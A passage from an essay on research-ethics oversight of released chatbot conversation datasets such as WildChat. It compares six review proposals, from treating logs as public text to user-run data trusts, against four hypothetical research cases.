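If the new owner instead released a redacted selection, the Common Rule would not prevent the release. American researchers could then download the file as publicly available information, and their ethics boards might never look at how the company had obtained the data.

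## Competing proposals for reviewing these datasets

Under existing rules, researchers who download a conversation dataset mostly decide for themselves whether their project needs review. Reformers disagree about who else should decide, and when. Four cases help to compare their proposals:

- A student counts how many WildChat prompts ask for code, letters or stories, and publishes the percentages.
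- A laboratory wants to publish the logs of its free chatbot.
- A team collects messages about self-harm from open datasets and publishes them as a benchmark, a standard test of how chatbots reply.
- A company fine-tunes a commercial writing assistant on released conversations.

### What the guidelines ask of researchers

American research rules grew out of the Belmont Report of 1979, which says researchers should respect people's choices, weigh harms against benefits, and distribute both fairly. These principles proved hard to apply to computing. According to *Four principles*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, the US government commissioned a new framework in 2010, partly because of ethical failures by computer security researchers. The result, the Department of Homeland Security's *The Menlo Report* (2012), keeps the three Belmont principles and adds respect for law and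 the public interest. It also says researchers should respect people whom a study affects but does not target, such as Siobhan, whose miscarriage the pharmacist mentioned.

The Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) published guidelines in 2002 and 2012. AoIR (2019) announced a third edition, which supplements them with material on big data and AI and covers every stage of a project rather than only its start. It also addresses the protection of researchers, which matters to anyone who has to read hundreds of messages about suicide. The guidelines mostly consist of questions rather than fixed rules. Under the 2012 edition, researchers have greater obligations to more vulnerable people.

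Careful researchers can apply these principles on their own. *AI Fiction in the Wild*, for example, acknowledges that studying and releasing WildChat conversations involves a trade-off. The proposals differ mainly over who should check the judgement of less careful researchers.

### Treating released conversations as public text

Some researchers think that nobody needs to review these datasets. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), which studied requests for advice in WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat, says it needed no ethics board review because the conversations were public and de-identified and it recruited no participants. *FormCoach* (2025), a study of AI exercise coaching, gives much the same answer to the NeurIPS checklist's question about ethics boards.

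This position lets anyone study the conversations, including people who have no university and therefore no review board. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* points out that without public data, only for-profit companies would know how people use chatbots for potentially addictive activities such as generating stories. The student's project is a good example of research that would gain nothing from a review, because her percentages expose nobody and cancelling the project would not remove any conversations from the internet.

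In *But the data is already public*, Zimmer (2012) shows how the same reasoning can go wrong. In 2008, researchers released data from the Facebook profiles of a college's first-year students, with names removed. The lead researcher said almost all of the data was already on Facebook. Without downloading the dataset, Zimmer worked out that the college was almost certainly Harvard. Five US states had only one student each in the data, so those students would be easy to identify. Research assistants from the same college had collected the profiles, probably including some that students had made visible only to other people there.

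The lead researcher also asked what hackers might want to do with the information. Zimmer replies that taking people's information out of the setting they chose is an affront to their dignity, even if nobody misuses it. That objection applies more strongly to ShareChat, whose users had only created a link, than to WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication.

Metcalf and Crawford (2016), in *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?*, object on more practical grounds that the risk depends on what someone does with data, not just on whether the data is public. New York City released records of 173 million taxi rides with hashed licence numbers. Outsiders soon reversed the hashes and could then work out drivers' incomes, and one researcher used stops at prayer times to guess which drivers were devout Muslims. No passenger or regulator had thought of the records as religious data. A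 rule that treats all public data alike cannot distinguish the student's count from that kind of profiling.

### Reviewing once and binding later users by licence

Under another proposal, an ethics board examines the dataset thoroughly before collection and release, and a licence governs everyone who uses it afterwards. The board can then still change the consent screen, the hashing and the choice of what to publish. Later researchers also don't have to repeat the paperwork.

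*EduWild* (2026) is a dataset of 1,726 conversations with chatbots that teachers had set up. A review board approved the study, and both teachers and users gave informed consent. Users reached the chatbots through anonymous links, so the conversations carry no user identifiers that a curator would later have to hide.

*RAW* (2026), which measures whether people leave after a chatbot refuses a request, shows how later researchers can respect the datasets' original terms. The researchers published labels, scores, embeddings and keys that match their results to conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Anyone who wants the full text must get it from the datasets' curators. This leaves the curators some control, although software can sometimes reconstruct approximate text from an embedding. *RAW* also acknowledges that users had not specifically anticipated this kind of research.

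For the laboratory, a single thorough review is clearly better than none, but it can fail, as Harvard's did. Harvard's board approved the Facebook project, and Zimmer could not find out whether its members had understood that the research assistants could see profiles hidden from outsiders. The terms of use forbade re-identification, but Zimmer doubted that people would read them and could not see how the researchers would enforce them.

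A review also goes out of date as it gets easier to identify people in the data. Curators could ask for a new review before each new version, or every three years. If the dataset failed, they could withdraw it from their own site, but they couldn't withdraw other people's copies. This proposal adds no limits beyond the licence on the self-harm benchmark or the commercial product, and an open licence allows both.

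### Reviewing each use according to its risk

If the risk depends on how a dataset is used, reviewers should examine each proposed use. Researchers could state on a short form whether they plan to identify people, link their conversations, infer private traits, quote text, single out people in distress or combine datasets. Those who answered "no" to every question could start immediately, and a board would review any project with a "yes".

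*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* shows why the form should include questions about private traits. The researchers took ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in four countries, removed messages in which people stated their age, gender or background, and used an open model to guess these traits from the remaining messages. The model scored 0.86 out of 1 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. It misclassified half of the women as men, often because they wrote about technical subjects. A ban on identifying people would not have covered these guesses, which could cause harm whether right or wrong.

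*RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI, applies a similar idea to access. The text is openly available, but researchers who want the voice recordings must pass vetting and submit a proposal, because a voice can identify its owner. The proposal is short enough that it should not discourage many serious applicants. A committee in a UK government department approved the collection.

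This approach has the most to offer for the benchmark. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a similar real benchmark, tests chatbots on WildChat messages, many of them from lonely or distressed people. The researchers released no user metadata, reported results in aggregate and withheld the longer conversations as a hidden test set. They note that the messages were already public, but picking the distressed ones out of several million makes them much easier to find. A reviewer might have asked whether rewritten messages would work as well.

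The main difficulty is deciding who assesses the risk. Researchers have an interest in finding it low, and Metcalf and Crawford themselves consider the harms of data science hard to predict. Boards have few precedents. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Character.AI that New York University's board judged exempt, describes the literature on the ethical use of chatbot data as still emerging. Boards could help one another by publishing short, anonymised accounts of their decisions.

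### Letting a committee decide on access

A data-access committee can refuse a risky project before the researchers see any text. Most proposals specifically for chatbot logs include a similar check. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, wants both a shared system for querying several companies' conversations and an independent repository of donated ones. It cites three models from medicine. UK Biobank admits approved researchers from anywhere in the world, the European Genome-phenome Archive releases genetic data under strict consent terms, and the US drug regulator's Sentinel system lets researchers send questions to hospitals and insurers and get back only the answers.

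*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) proposes that companies give different groups different levels of access. Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand what they needed. CDT's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) recommended direct access to chat logs, alongside data donation and published statistics on high-risk uses. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* recommends that data holders keep the text in a secure environment, ban profiling as well as re-identification, and continue testing what a model can infer from the text.

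A committee can't be more independent than the organisation that appoints it. Through its *Economic Research Exchange*, OpenAI invites outsiders to propose studies using its data and may follow up with those whose proposals match its research priorities. A study of whether ChatGPT worsens delusions would presumably not match those priorities. Anthropic gave the three outside groups in its 2026 pilot more freedom. They could publish findings that were inconvenient for the company, which could object only on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidential information or accuracy, although disputes about accuracy can be wide-ranging.

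A better committee would include privacy specialists, outside researchers and chatbot users, and would publish its reasons for refusing applications. The laboratory could hand its logs to such a committee. The benchmark team might then run its test without publishing the messages, and the committee could refuse the company access or set conditions on it. This would not work for WildChat, because anyone the committee refused could download a copy elsewhere.

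### Funders, conferences and hosting sites as checkpoints

Funders, publishers and data repositories could require review, since researchers depend on them. Stanford has tried this with its Ethics and Society Review, described in *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021). Applicants for certain AI grants write a statement of their project's risks and how they will reduce them. At least two academics from different fields read it, and the university's AI institute does not release the money until the process is complete.

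In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 projects. It asked all six large projects and ten of the 35 smaller ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported every project. In a survey of the smaller projects' lead researchers, 58 per cent felt that the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

One team planned to measure stress at work but had promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel held two rounds of discussion with the team before the research began and got a modest improvement. The team agreed to explain in every paper its privacy protections and why they mattered.

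The survey covered only 23 of the 35 projects and had no baseline, and a few interviewees had chosen the grant programme partly because of the review. The survey measures satisfaction better than results. The panel considers risks to society and leaves risks to research participants to the ordinary ethics board. For a conversation dataset, the funder would have to widen the panel's remit, or both bodies could overlook the risks to the pharmacist.

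*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that other funders' criteria usually concern public benefit, so applicants have little reason to mention harm. A funder could still stop the laboratory from collecting conversations under a vague consent screen, but not the company, which needs no grant.

Conferences have less influence than they appear to, because they review work after it is finished. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) searched for later versions of 1,857 papers that reviewers at ICLR, a major AI conference, had flagged on ethical grounds and that had not appeared there. They found 446. Of these, 217 had no changes relevant to the concern, 153 had mainly changes in wording, and only 76 (17 per cent) had different methods or procedures, such as new consent arrangements or fewer identifiers.

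The other 83 per cent should not necessarily have changed, since some flags may have been mistaken. The study also omits projects that researchers abandoned after a flag, which would be the strongest effect a flag could have. But in most of the 25 review histories that Nishi and colleagues read closely, only one reviewer had raised the ethical concern, and researchers often dropped their promises once the paper was rejected. Nishi and colleagues recommend an ethics check before the main submission, and a duty to disclose earlier flags confidentially to the next conference. Both seem sensible, and the second would take very little effort.

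A hosting site such as Hugging Face could reach curators who have no funder and never submit a paper. It could refuse to list a conversation dataset until the curator explains how users consented and how they can ask to have their conversations removed. Checking the answers for every dataset would take a large staff, and a curator who disliked the questions could use another site.

### Giving users a continuing say

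The proposals above all leave the decision to people other than the users. Under a data trust, trustees would hold the conversations and have a legal duty to act in the users' interests. A lighter version is a panel of users who consider new kinds of research as they arise. WildChat's curators, for example, could have consulted such a panel before changing the dataset's licence.

Donated histories suit this arrangement best, because the researchers can stay in touch with the donors. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, 300 people used their right of access under European law to obtain their ChatGPT histories and gave them to researchers. The team will delete the histories within three years of the project's end, as the ethics board suggested. A trust could instead ask the donors at that point whether they wanted to continue, and keep the histories of those who agreed. That would preserve more evidence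 for anyone checking the study.

A panel could approve projects like the student's once and never discuss them again. It would have more to contribute on the self-harm benchmark, especially if some members had been through a crisis. It might let the company use conversations about spreadsheets but not about illness, or it might ask the company for payment.

However, a panel may not represent the people it speaks for. The Center for Humane Technology warns that donated conversations may represent only people who like to donate, and panels of volunteers may likewise represent only people who like to volunteer. Panels are also the least tested of the proposals, and curators of datasets from services without accounts would have to recruit strangers to speak for the users.

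### Where the proposals agree and differ

| Proposal | Student counts prompts | Laboratory releases logs | Team builds self-harm benchmark | Company fine-tunes product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | Starts at once | No rule until the logs are public | Starts at once | Starts at once |
| One review, then a licence | Starts at once | Full review before collection and release | Whatever the licence allows | Whatever the licence allows |
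| Review by risk | Short form | Full review | Full review | Full review, if the company has a board |
| Access committee | Short application | Committee holds the logs | Test probably allowed, text kept private | Refusal or strict conditions |
| Funder, conference or host | Conference checklist | Funder checks early, host checks late | Conference or host may object | Usually no check |
| Trust or panel | Standing permission | Users help to set the terms | Users decide | Users decide, perhaps for a fee |

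All six proposals would let the student go ahead, though a committee might delay her. Five would have someone examine the laboratory's release first; the public-text position barely addresses it because the logs are not yet public. The proposals differ mainly on the benchmark and the product. A licence, committee or trust can bind a company only if the curator has kept some control over the text, so the laboratory's decision largely determines which proposals remain possible for everyone else.

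### The costs of review

The most familiar complaint about review is delay, which can do harm. Metcalf and Crawford describe a hospital study in which a simple checklist for inserting catheters saved 1,500 lives in 18 months. The researchers faced penalties because they had not obtained consent from every patient and practitioner. Chatbot research is rarely that urgent, but if researchers have to wait three months to study a model's replies to suicidal users, the model may no longer be in use.

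Anthropic found its pilot slow and expensive. Checking privacy again after every change to a question would have made the studies infeasible, so the outside groups first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude conversations, which are less casual. Even so, the controlled studies relied on an open dataset, which is a problem for proposals to replace open datasets with controlled access.

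Review also wastes time if the reviewers do not understand the data. *Internet-mediated research*, guidance from UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, warns that people often wrongly assume social media posts are in the public domain, and says ethics committees may need an independent expert. Few boards will have a member who knows why hashing an IP address without a key is unsafe, but several universities could share an adviser who does.

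The burden also varies between countries. A student at one university may need no approval to use WildChat, while a collaborator abroad waits for a full committee review or has no committee to ask. Boards could accept one another's decisions or let one of them decide for a whole project. Either would reduce duplication, but a distant board may miss local dangers. An American university's board approved *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, whose participants lived in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The researchers themselves decided not to have a model guess Indian participants' castes because they feared legitimising caste profiling. A less thoughtful team might have gone ahead, so a project like this should have at least one reviewer from each country.

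The most serious drawback of strict review for public datasets is that it could push research into companies that have no review board. In Facebook's "emotional contagion" experiment, the company altered the emotional tone of nearly 700,000 people's news feeds. Metcalf and Crawford report that Cornell University's board approved a Cornell scientist's part in the study because Facebook already had the data, and that the company does not appear to have sought independent review. A chatbot company can likewise analyse its own users' conversations immediately, while a university researcher waits for permission to read ones that are already public. Outsiders may then be unable to check the company's results unless someone can repeat the work on open data, as *Adopt ≠ Adapt* did with WildChat.

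This is a good reason to keep review light for low-risk uses of open data, but not to abandon it for other uses. Companies can also review their own research. Bernstein and colleagues cite a Microsoft programme that has done so since 2013, and suggest that other companies could make new staff positions depend on a review, much as Stanford does with grants. Managers could still overrule an internal board when a product was at stake, so its decisions would need to be public for outsiders to put much trust in them.
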